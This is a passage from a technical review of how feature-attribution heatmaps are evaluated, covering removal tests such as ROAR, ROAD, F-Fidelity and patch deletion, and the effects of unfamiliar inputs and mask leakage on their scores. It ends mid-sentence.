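One reply, made by Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, is that the cause of the fall in the model's score is known even if the images are unfamiliar. For a single trained model, the prediction changed because the researcher replaced some features. The model might have responded differently if its training data had included such inputs, but then it would have been a different model.

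An experiment that Hooker and colleagues present as evidence against testing without retraining supports this reply. They generated data with 16 features, all containing a shared noise signal. Only four also carried information about the label, and this information was much weaker than the noise. They then fitted a linear model, which can use the other 12 features to estimate the noise and subtract it from those four. Without retraining, removing the 12 uninformative features first quickly lowered the accuracy. Hooker and colleagues take this as a failure of the test, because the worst possible ranking looked informative. But the fitted model uses those 12 features, so the drop in accuracy correctly reflects its dependence on them.

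The reply establishes that the replacement caused the fall, but not that the fall measures what the model used in the original input, which is what a heatmap is supposed to show. Hase and colleagues think the objection needs a better argument, and they base theirs on people's expectation that importance scores reflect what the model learned from its data. For inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on the random starting weights and on settings the developer chose, because training did not teach the model how to respond to such inputs. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

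Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the researcher replaces it with a mask token, which is then the entire input. That input never appeared when the model was trained on the task. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first model gives the mask token 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90, the word's importance is 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second.

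Hase and colleagues also measured how much the replacement method matters for text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa models from ten random seeds on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens under each of five replacement methods, so differences in accuracy between the methods had to come from the replacement.

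The two best methods were using mask tokens and blocking the model's attention to the removed tokens. Replacing tokens with zeros was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than using mask tokens for BERT on film reviews. The drop in accuracy therefore depends partly on the replacement method, even when the model and the removed words are the same, so the fixed-model reply does not justify treating every drop as lost evidence.

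### Using the same fill, a better fill or another order

Researchers can also reply that every heatmap is tested with the same fill, so the comparison is fair even if all the scores are too high. This would work if unfamiliarity affected all masks equally, but the last step of the objection is that it doesn't. Wang and Wang's experiment supports the objection, because it used the same fill for Grad-CAM and the diluted masks. The reply is more convincing for heatmaps with similar masks, such as two versions of LRP. Removing square patches instead of single pixels should also make masks more alike, although patches can still be scattered or adjacent.

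Better fills address the first step by making the altered images less unusual. Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion inpainting helped with a vision transformer, but better fills do not fully answer the objection. Qiu and colleagues point out that a generated image can look plausible and still not belong to the training distribution. The dog photograph in the 2020 review lost its score with an inpainted fill.

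In the text experiment, the most elaborate replacement method, which averaged the model's predictions over words proposed by a language model, did worst in many cases. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. Unfamiliar inputs may not fully explain this, since a plausible new word can also carry evidence for the wrong label.

Changing the removal order takes less computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) cites experiments by Srinivas and colleagues in which random scores did about as well as real attribution methods when the highest-scored pixels were removed first (MoRF). The paper takes this as a sign that MoRF is more prone to artefacts, meaning changes in output caused by the alteration itself, and it uses LeRF instead, which removes the lowest-scored pixels first.

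LeRF may reduce the disturbance early in the test if the lowest-scored pixels are background that has little effect on the network's output. But later steps replace most of the photograph, so the images still become unlike the training data. Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly under LeRF because of missingness bias. LeRF also tests something different from MoRF, so it cannot simply replace MoRF.

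### Estimating the size of the error

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Deep Neural Networks*, accept that artefacts occur and try to put a limit on how much of the fall in accuracy the artefacts can explain. They measured a ResNet-50's accuracy as they removed pixels from ImageNet photographs. They call the area between the starting accuracy and the accuracy curve F for MoRF removal and U for LeRF removal. Each area is the sum of a part due to lost information and a part due to artefacts, so F = F_info + F_art.

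Comparing two ways of filling in the removed pixels gives a lower bound on how much of the accuracy loss comes from artefacts. Accuracy fell faster when random noise replaced the top-ranked pixels than when the image's average colour did. If the average colour removes all the information in those pixels, the extra loss with noise must come from artefacts. That condition fails for objects of roughly the average colour, because the fill barely changes them.

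To find a maximum, Brocki and Chung assume that removing information cannot raise accuracy, so the artefacts in LeRF removal can be no larger than U. If artefacts depended only on the number of removed pixels, U would also be the maximum for MoRF removal. To allow for the shape of the masks, they take masks from other images and shift them by 10 to 100 pixels horizontally and vertically, wrapping pixels that leave one edge around to the opposite edge.

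A shifted mask hits relevant pixels only by chance, so MoRF and LeRF masks should remove about the same amount of information. Any remaining difference between their areas, F_s − U_s, must then come from artefacts. This gives

F_art ≤ U + max(F_s − U_s, 0).

For U and U_s, they used squared SmoothGrad, the attribution method with the smallest LeRF area. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image, and the squared version squares the gradients before averaging. They filled in the removed pixels with a blur strong enough to reduce a whole photograph to a colour gradient. The table gives the areas, multiplied by 100, for removing up to 20% and up to 40% of the pixels.

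| Ranking | F at 20% | Artefacts, at most | F at 40% | Artefacts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sensitivity | 3.8 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Random | 2.1 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 3.0 |

With the largest possible error subtracted, gradient sensitivity still scores 3.4 at 20%, well above the random order's uncorrected 2.1. At 40%, it scores 10.9 against 8.1. Artefacts could account for up to 38% of the random order's area at 20%, but at most 11% of any attribution method's. The error does seem to differ between masks, but here it makes the attribution methods look worse relative to random order.

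The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that artefacts do not depend on the particular image. A mask from another photograph would not reproduce an adversarial effect like the one in the dog picture, so the estimate would miss it. Brocki and Chung acknowledge this uncertainty and compared their results with a test that crops and enlarges the relevant area instead of masking pixels. All four methods also beat random scores in that test. Their results are good evidence against the claim that ordinary artefacts explain the whole lead over chance, at least with a strong blur as the fill, but weaker evidence against the suspicion that integrated gradients finds adversarial pixels.

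Removing pixels according to a shifted heatmap from another image would also be a fairer baseline for a compact heatmap than removing scattered single pixels, because the holes would be similar in size and shape to those the compact heatmap produces.

### Correcting the output for unfamiliarity

Qiu and colleagues try to correct every output on the curve by multiplying it by an inlier score s, which approximates the probability that the altered image belongs to the original distribution. They train a separate network to produce this score, which depends on how closely the image's features resemble those of the nearest class. The score is 1 for the unaltered photograph and 0 for a completely grey image. The corrected deletion score, called Deletion+, is the area under the curve of f(x_k) · s_k instead of f(x_k).

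Deletion+ multiplies the network's output by the image's inlier score because the probability that an image is both familiar and a dog equals the probability that it is familiar times the probability that a familiar image like it shows a dog. The multiplication lowers the output, which makes sense if the network is too confident about strange images. But the objection to removal tests is mostly that outputs are too low. Suppose a scattered mask destroys no evidence but lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.45, and the altered image has an inlier score of 0.5. The corrected output is 0.225, even further from 0.90. Deletion+ can therefore reward a heatmap because removing the pixels it ranks highly makes the image look strange.

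The published results do not resolve this objection. Qiu and colleagues used the inlier score to improve RISE, which scores pixels by averaging the model's outputs over many randomly covered copies of an image. On the Pascal VOC dataset with a ResNet-50, the new version did worse than RISE on ordinary deletion (0.212 against 0.187) but better on Deletion+ (0.083 against 0.120). The new version and Deletion+ both use the inlier score, so the better Deletion+ result is weak evidence that the new version's heatmaps are more faithful.

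### Training the model on altered inputs

A more direct answer is to include altered inputs in the training data. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each text to the training batches, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. On texts with missing tokens, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the replacement methods almost disappeared.

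The extra training changed the explanation scores a great deal. One method, which tries random sets of tokens and keeps the best-scoring one, fell from 55.78 to 31.62 points in comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. Hase and colleagues suggest that removing tokens more easily pushes models without the extra training towards extreme outputs.

The new training could also change how the methods ranked. Anchors looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same. On SNLI, its sufficiency score with the standard models was 11.93, better than LIME's 20.00 (lower is better). After the new training, LIME did better, scoring 27.08 to Anchors' 30.96.

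Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, did something similar for images. In about half of the training batches, they set random pixels and small squares to zero, as their removal test would do later. This lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101, a dataset of food photographs.

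They then measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. On Food101 without the extra training, squared SmoothGrad had the largest area, 31.2, while integrated gradients with signed scores had only 11.6. With the extra training, squared SmoothGrad stayed at 31.3, but integrated gradients rose to 67.7, and a signed version of SmoothGrad had the largest area, 69.4.

Signed LeRF removal starts with the pixels that count against the class, so the logit should rise at first. It did in the network with the extra training, but in the standard network it fell immediately. Brocki and Chung suggest that artefacts had hidden the benefit of removing evidence against the class. This fits the results well, but they computed new heatmaps for the network with the extra training, so better heatmaps may also have contributed to its higher scores.

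Developers who can accept the small loss of accuracy can train their model this way before they use it, so the model they test is also the one that makes the decisions. This training is less helpful for a model already in use. A second network trained this way may respond more sensibly to missing pixels, but the high score of integrated gradients on that network does not show that the heatmaps are faithful to the original model.

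## Retraining or fine-tuning the model on altered images

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2018 so that the test images would resemble the training images. They trained new networks for each attribution method, on images with that method's highest-ranked pixels removed. Brocki and Chung instead trained a single network on randomly altered images and used it to test every heatmap.

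1. Train a network on intact images and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10% of the pixels with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are five networks, and average their accuracies.
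6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, using the original heatmaps each time.
7. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels.

The new networks train on images with mean-coloured holes, so the holes should no longer lower accuracy just because they are unfamiliar. If removing the pixels that the heatmap marks as most relevant still lowers accuracy more than removing random pixels, those pixels contain information that the rest of the image cannot replace.

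Hooker and colleagues checked this on the artificial data described earlier, removing the 12 uninformative features before the 4 informative ones. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

This answer is right about the data, but it shows how retraining can change what the test measures. The original model relied on those 12 features to cancel the noise. Once they are gone, a refitted model can cancel it by comparing the four informative features with one another. Its steady accuracy therefore doesn't show that the original model ignored the 12 removed features.

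### What ROAR found

The main experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food101 and Birdsnap, a dataset of bird photographs. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels, including random order and a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using a model. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, after 90% of the pixels were removed; lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

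| Pixels removed first | ImageNet | Food101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edges (Sobel filter) | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

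Gradient sensitivity, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than both random order and the edge filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On Food101, networks still reached 83.14% accuracy after losing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, did far better than everything else.

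Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the gap. Squaring the scores of a single heatmap, which ranks pixels by absolute value, made the three basic methods only slightly better than random order. They also noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. Compact holes are harder to fill in from neighbouring pixels, which may have given these two methods an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

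They also ran the opposite test, "keep and retrain", which leaves only the highest-scored pixels in place. With integrated gradients on Food101, networks reached 82.35% accuracy when trained on the top 10% of pixels, 80.87% on the bottom 10%, and about 68% on a random 10%. The scores therefore did not simply rank pixels from most to least informative, since the bottom 10% should then have done worse than a random selection. Later researchers traced such results to the shape of the masks and to pixels with negative scores.

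### A different network, and a large bill

Retraining produces a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. Steady accuracy is harder to interpret, because the removed pixels may have been useless or the image may contain the same information elsewhere.

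When features are redundant, a perfect heatmap can score worse than a random ordering. Suppose each input has four features. Two are identical copies of the label, which takes two equally common values, and the other two are noise. The original model uses only the first copy, so a correct heatmap ranks that copy first and the other three features tied for last. If the tie-breaking rule removes a noise feature second, the other copy remains, and a retrained model is 100% accurate. Removing two features at random deletes both copies in one input out of six. The retrained model has to guess on those inputs, so its accuracy is about 92%, and this larger drop in accuracy gives the random ordering a better score.

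Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, since a sudden drop can reveal when the last copy disappears. For models known to ignore certain inputs, they recommend masking those inputs before retraining. They consider this unnecessary for deep networks because every input contributes. But a network can give one copy much less weight than another, and retraining can reverse those weights.

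Retraining also gives an average result over a dataset. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that retraining does not directly assess the original explanation of a specific input. A doctor deciding whether to trust the heatmap for one scan would learn only how well the heatmap method works in general.

Retraining requires a lot of computation because every point on the curve needs new networks. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets, including those for the keep-and-retrain variant, and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. Computing the heatmaps adds to this. At the speeds Samek and colleagues measured on VGG-16, explaining ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take less than two hours with LRP but about six days with occlusion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that researchers have applied ROAR only at small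 scale because of the computation required, but counts the test among the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar images.

### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining introduces a new problem, because the new network can learn from which pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A reasonable heatmap marks the object, so ROAR covers it with the mean colour. A retrained network can then give the right answer from the position of the covered area. Its accuracy stays high, so the heatmap gets a bad score even though it marked the object correctly.

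They describe the effect with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. I(A; B | D) is the same quantity for someone who already knows D. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

or, in words, outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator.

The outcome is how much information the altered image gives about the class, which limits the accuracy of any retrained network. With two equally common classes, the best possible accuracy is 50% at 0 bits, between 75% and 89% at half a bit, and 100% at 1 bit. Feature information, which the test is meant to measure, is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask. Mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is what the mask would still add for someone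 who has seen the altered image, so it is small when the holes are easy to recognise.

In the left/right task, assume that the background is plain and the mask covers the whole object.

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Matches the background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

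Both rows use the same mask and heatmap, but only the second fill allows the test to show that the heatmap marked all the evidence.

#### How much real masks reveal

Rong and colleagues measured how much class information the masks leak on CIFAR-10, using integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three smoothed variants of each. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which are black-and-white patterns with no pixel values from the photographs. For integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A mask can reveal the class by following the outline of an object, such as a horse.

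They then trained a small network to pick out the replaced pixels. It made almost no mistakes when those pixels were filled with the mean colour, so the mitigator must have been close to zero. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that masks can distort ROAR's results. They don't show how much the retrained networks relied on the masks, because those networks could also learn from the remaining pixels.

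The choice of class to explain also affects the leak. A heatmap for the true class depends on the label, and *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that the features such a heatmap selects can reveal more about the label than the whole input does. A heatmap computed from the input alone cannot do this, because processing an image never adds information about its label. Explaining the model's predicted class therefore removes the worst form of the leak, but the mask can still reveal the prediction, which for an accurate model is nearly always the label.

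### Noisy linear imputation and ROAD

The identity suggests making the removed regions hard to recognise. *Hide&Seek* (2026), which trains a network to select the features behind its own predictions, argues for filling in removed features conditionally on the remaining ones. The altered inputs then have the same distribution as real ones, so a network cannot distinguish them.

That argument works when the choice of features to remove does not depend on the input, but a heatmap makes that choice depend on the input. In the left/right task, every image contains an object. If the right half is empty and the test removes the left half, a correct conditional fill has to put an object back on the left. The retrained network can then still answer correctly every time, even though the hole is no longer visible.

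Rong and colleagues chose a simpler fill, called noisy linear imputation. It treats each removed pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x_{i,j} = 1/6 · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1, and direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours of a missing pixel are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on one another, so a computer solves them together. The last step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network cannot detect replaced pixels by their exact fit to the formula. In the left/right task, this fill would extend the plain background over the object.

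Rong and colleagues ranked their eight attribution methods with each version of the test and compared the rankings using Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Rankings compared (CIFAR-10) | Mean colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
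| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the mean colour and the model was retrained, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad ranked best of the four integrated-gradients variants in LeRF order and worst in MoRF order. With the new fill, it ranked first in both orders.

Retraining now barely changed the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. Their test, "remove and debias" (ROAD), measures the original network's accuracy on images filled by noisy linear imputation. Evaluating integrated gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Nearly all of the time saved comes from not retraining. The same test with a mean-colour fill took 18 seconds.

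#### How far the results carry

ROAD also agreed with retraining on larger images. On Food101, the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining was 0.81 in both orders. The agreement between MoRF and LeRF did not carry over to these images, and without retraining it fell from 0.32 with the mean colour to −0.03 with noisy linear imputation. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves were often so close that small differences could change the ranking.

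Rong and colleagues also filled in the removed pixels with a generative model. These fills were the hardest to recognise, so they should have reduced leakage the most, but the agreement between MoRF and LeRF on CIFAR-10 was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. Leakage therefore cannot be the only reason the two orders disagree. They also measure different things, and Rong and colleagues concede that perfect agreement may not be desirable.

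ROAD also should not be treated as a faster version of ROAR, because its MoRF ranking had a correlation with the original ROAR of 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on Food101. The correlation of 0.84 is with a retrained test that uses the new fill.

ROAD is now a common choice where retraining is impractical. Its noisy linear imputation makes the altered images much less disruptive to the original network, but does not fully remove the shift to unfamiliar images. When Rong and colleagues removed the top half of the pixels by integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the original network reached 45.6% accuracy with this fill and 14.7% with the mean colour. Retrained networks reached 67.5% and 75.0%, so the original network still loses accuracy that a retrained one can recover. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a paper on AI in vehicles, prefers ROAD to ROAR because it avoids retraining, but overstates the benefit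 by saying that ROAD also avoids the shift. Noisy linear imputation also turns large gaps into smooth smears, which can affect the scores.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

Another way to stop the leak is to train the network on masks that don't depend on the heatmaps. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on images with randomly removed pixels, so the same copy can be used for every attribution method. Brocki and Chung's approach is similar, but F-Fidelity also limits what the test itself removes.

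To test a heatmap, the researcher takes its s highest-scored pixels, removes a random selection of them, and measures the drop in accuracy over several such selections. The number removed is

min(α · s, β · n)

where n is the number of pixels in the image, α is the share of the top pixels to remove, and β is the largest share of the image removed during fine-tuning. For example, take an image of 10,000 pixels with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. If s is 1,000, the test removes 500 pixels. If s is 4,000, half would be 2,000, so the cap reduces the number to 1,000. A second measure removes pixels from outside the top s in the same way, and there a small drop is good.

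The cap controls the number of missing pixels but not how close together they are. With s = 2,000 in the same example, the test removes half the pixels in what may be a single compact area, whereas fine-tuning removed a tenth of the pixels across the whole image. The test images are closer to the training images than they would be under plain removal, but they still don't match.

Zheng and colleagues checked their test on heatmaps whose correct order they could assume in advance. They mixed 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% noise into a heatmap, since more noise should make it less faithful. The table compares each test's order with the expected one when the test removes top-ranked pixels from images for a ResNet. A score of −1 is perfect, and 1 means the test ranked the heatmaps backwards.

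| Test | CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny-ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| Capped-down removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The third row shows R-Fidelity, an earlier test that also removes only a random part of the top pixels. It matches F-Fidelity in three of the four columns, so removing fewer pixels accounts for much of the improvement. Fine-tuning improved the result only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where F-Fidelity's order was still not entirely correct.

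ROAR's 0.99 for Grad-CAM means that it gave better scores to noisier heatmaps. Mask leakage could explain this, because the shape of a clean Grad-CAM mask may reveal the class, and noise destroys that shape. Plain removal has a different weakness, because noise scatters the holes, and Wang and Wang found that scattered holes disturb an ordinary network more.

All four tests put the image heatmaps in the correct order when they removed low-ranked pixels instead. On film reviews (SST-2), plain removal already ordered the heatmaps perfectly, whether it removed high-ranked or low-ranked text. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how much accuracy a model loses when random parts of its input are missing, and using plain removal if the loss is small.

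F-Fidelity can also help estimate how many pixels matter. Zheng and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which pixels fall into groups of equal influence and the heatmap ranks the groups correctly. The drop in accuracy grows as s increases to the size of the most influential group. Once the cap applies, a larger s only spreads the same number of removals over less important pixels, so the drop shrinks. If the most influential group is large enough for the cap to apply, the curve peaks where s equals that group's size.

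### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match training and test images exactly by making the removals much simpler. To compute their in-domain single deletion score, they divide each image into 16 patches. They fine-tune the network for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), setting one randomly chosen patch to zero in half of the images. They then follow these steps for each test image:

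1. Delete each patch by itself and record how far the logit of the target class falls.
2. Add up the heatmap's scores within each patch.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 falls and the 16 sums.

The final score is the average correlation over all images. The changes do not accumulate, so there is no perturbation curve. The position of the missing patch is random during fine-tuning, so the mask cannot leak information about the class.

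Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours, but the fine-tuned network can be used to test any number of attribution methods. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on intact images from 76.12% to 76.92%. When Hesse and colleagues deleted whichever patch hurt accuracy the most, accuracy fell to 41.94% for the original network and 53.97% for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning reduced the drop in accuracy by about a third, so deleting even a single patch can produce a sizeable artefact.

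They also checked how much fine-tuning had changed the network. The original ResNet-50 and its fine-tuned version differed by 0.049 on average in the probability they gave the target class, compared with 0.133 for the original and a VGG-16. The two versions' Grad-CAM heatmaps were similarly close. ROAR lacks this useful check, although similar probabilities and heatmaps don't prove that the two versions work in the same way.

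Of the methods that work with any standard network, integrated gradients with a random-noise baseline did best on ResNet-50, with a score of 0.255. Grad-CAM scored 0.236, integrated gradients with a zero baseline 0.196 and gradient sensitivity 0.127. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM had come first, with 0.342 against 0.261 for integrated gradients with the noise baseline. The full rankings with and without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, so fine-tuning mostly preserved the order.

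All of these scores are low. BagNet-33, a network that classifies an image by combining evidence from small windows, scored 0.797 with its built-in heatmaps. This design suits the test because deleting a patch removes little besides that patch's evidence. In a network whose patches interact, no single list of patch scores can fully describe what the network does.

The ranking hardly depended on the fill. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and the test with noise or blur instead of zeros, the new rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original. This is an advantage over ordinary removal tests, whose rankings can change considerably with the fill.

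However, the test is coarse and limited. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each patch is 56 pixels wide, and the score ignores where a heatmap places relevance within a patch. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate them well. Deleting one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence.

### Negative scores and smaller updates

Hesse and colleagues found that taking absolute values lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.196 to 0.111. In an ordinary MoRF or LeRF test, where the changes accumulate, taking absolute values had raised the score. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that signs also affect ROAR. Removing the highest signed scores first leaves the most negative pixels in place, and a retrained network can learn a great deal from them.

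For example, suppose a stroke appears in 100 images of a "1" and 50 images of a "7". It is stronger evidence for a "1", so it gets a positive score in the ones and a negative score in the sevens. ROAR therefore removes it from the ones and leaves it in the sevens. Before the removal, only a third of the images with the stroke were sevens. Afterwards all of them are, so a retrained network can identify these sevens from the stroke alone. As with mask leakage, the network learns from a pattern that the removal created.

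A correct heatmap can contain negative scores. If a pixel raises the logit for "7" by 1 and the logit for "1" by 3, it can lower the probability of "7". A correct explanation of that probability would then give the pixel a negative score.

One remedy is to rank pixels by absolute value before removing them. Cai and colleagues prefer the keep-and-retrain test, which keeps the pixels with the highest signed scores. Hooker and colleagues had dismissed this test because it barely distinguished between heatmap methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed heatmaps with squared ones, which made ROAR seem better at distinguishing between methods than it is.

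In their comparison, they kept 10% of the pixels and retrained the model. Integrated gradients came first on all three datasets, ahead of SmoothGrad and gradient sensitivity. On STL-10, a dataset of small photographs, keeping the pixels it ranked highest gave 71.99% accuracy, compared with 60.19% for random pixels. Keeping the pixels it ranked lowest gave 60.66%, so its top-ranked pixels were clearly more useful than its bottom-ranked ones. But for gradient sensitivity on CIFAR-10, the bottom 10% gave higher accuracy (74.05%) than the top 10% (72.58%), and both beat random pixels (63.34%).

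The mask can still reveal the class when a test keeps the most relevant pixels instead of removing them. Rong and colleagues describe a meaningless heatmap whose masks start at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. A network retrained on the masked images could classify them perfectly from the position of the mask, which would give the heatmap the best possible score in a keep-and-retrain test. This effect may partly explain the high accuracies that Cai and colleagues report.

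They also treat the fact that integrated gradients ranked first as a sign that the test works, because there are theoretical reasons to prefer a method with an explicit baseline. But they filled the removed pixels with that same baseline, which can give the method an advantage, so its ranking is only weak support for the test.

#### Updating only the last layer

Cai and colleagues also reduce how much the network can change. One version of their test fine-tunes the whole network on the altered images. A faster version updates only the final classification layer, using 10% of the training images and 10% of the epochs, which makes it about 100 times as fast as full retraining. The earlier layers don't change, so the classification layer can use only patterns that the original network already detects. This should also make it harder for the network to learn to predict the class from the masks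 themselves, although Cai and colleagues did not test that directly.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, keeping the top 10% of pixels by integrated gradients gave 24.74% accuracy, against 12.98% for random pixels. A version that averages over noisy copies of the image reached 35.61%. On SwinT, a vision transformer, plain integrated gradients barely beat random pixels, at 9.92% against 8.01%, while the averaged version reached 42.92%.

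One proposed explanation is that effects can cancel along the straight path from the baseline to the image. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², the output is 0 everywhere on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of 0. But setting either input back to 0 changes the output to 1. Adding noise moves the calculation off the path and can reveal the effect.

With a random 10% of the pixels left, updating only the last layer gave 12.98% accuracy, far below the 63.53% that Hooker and colleagues reached with full retraining. The fills and training procedures were not identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that freezing the earlier layers leaves much of the disturbance from unfamiliar images in place.

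For a network already in use, fine-tuning one copy on randomly masked images is probably the best compromise, as long as the researcher checks how closely the copy's outputs and heatmaps match the original's. Full retraining is better for finding which pixels in a dataset carry information that any network could learn.

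## Heatmaps that score well for reasons other than faithfulness

A removal test can score any ordering of pixels, including one that has nothing to do with the model. An ordering may score well because it starts with the pixels the model relies on, but also because the shape of its masks happens to raise the score, or because the method that produced it removes pixels in the same way as the test. Some methods even train to optimize the test score directly.

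Some related measures are very easy to satisfy. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) mentions Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap from Poppi and colleagues that can outscore leading methods on existing measures. Average drop shows how this can happen. To compute it, researchers rescale the heatmap to between 0 and 1, multiply the image by it, and record how much the model's confidence falls. A heatmap with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything. It is harder to get a good perturbation curve this way, because a uniform heatmap doesn't rank the pixels and does no better than chance if the researcher breaks ties at random.

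### Blurred heatmaps

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested whether they could improve a heatmap's score without using the model. They computed heatmaps for networks trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CUB-200 (200 bird species), then smoothed each heatmap with two filters that don't use the image, the label or the network. Max-pooling replaces each value in the heatmap with the highest value in the 3 by 3 window around it. The Gaussian filter replaces it with a weighted average of the surrounding values.

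They then ran ROAR and ROAD on the original and smoothed heatmaps, removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. The table shows how often smoothing lowered accuracy, which counts as an improvement in these tests.

| Test | Max-pooling | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The 81 comparisons cover three datasets, nine kinds of heatmap and three removal levels, with accuracies averaged over five runs. The counts show only the direction of each change, and some of the differences were small. Smoothing helped most on CUB-200 and had no clear effect on Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse.

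The better scores cannot mean that the smoothed heatmaps contain more information about the model. Let A be the original heatmap, Ã the smoothed one, X the image, and Z the model and attribution method behind the heatmap. The data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, then gives

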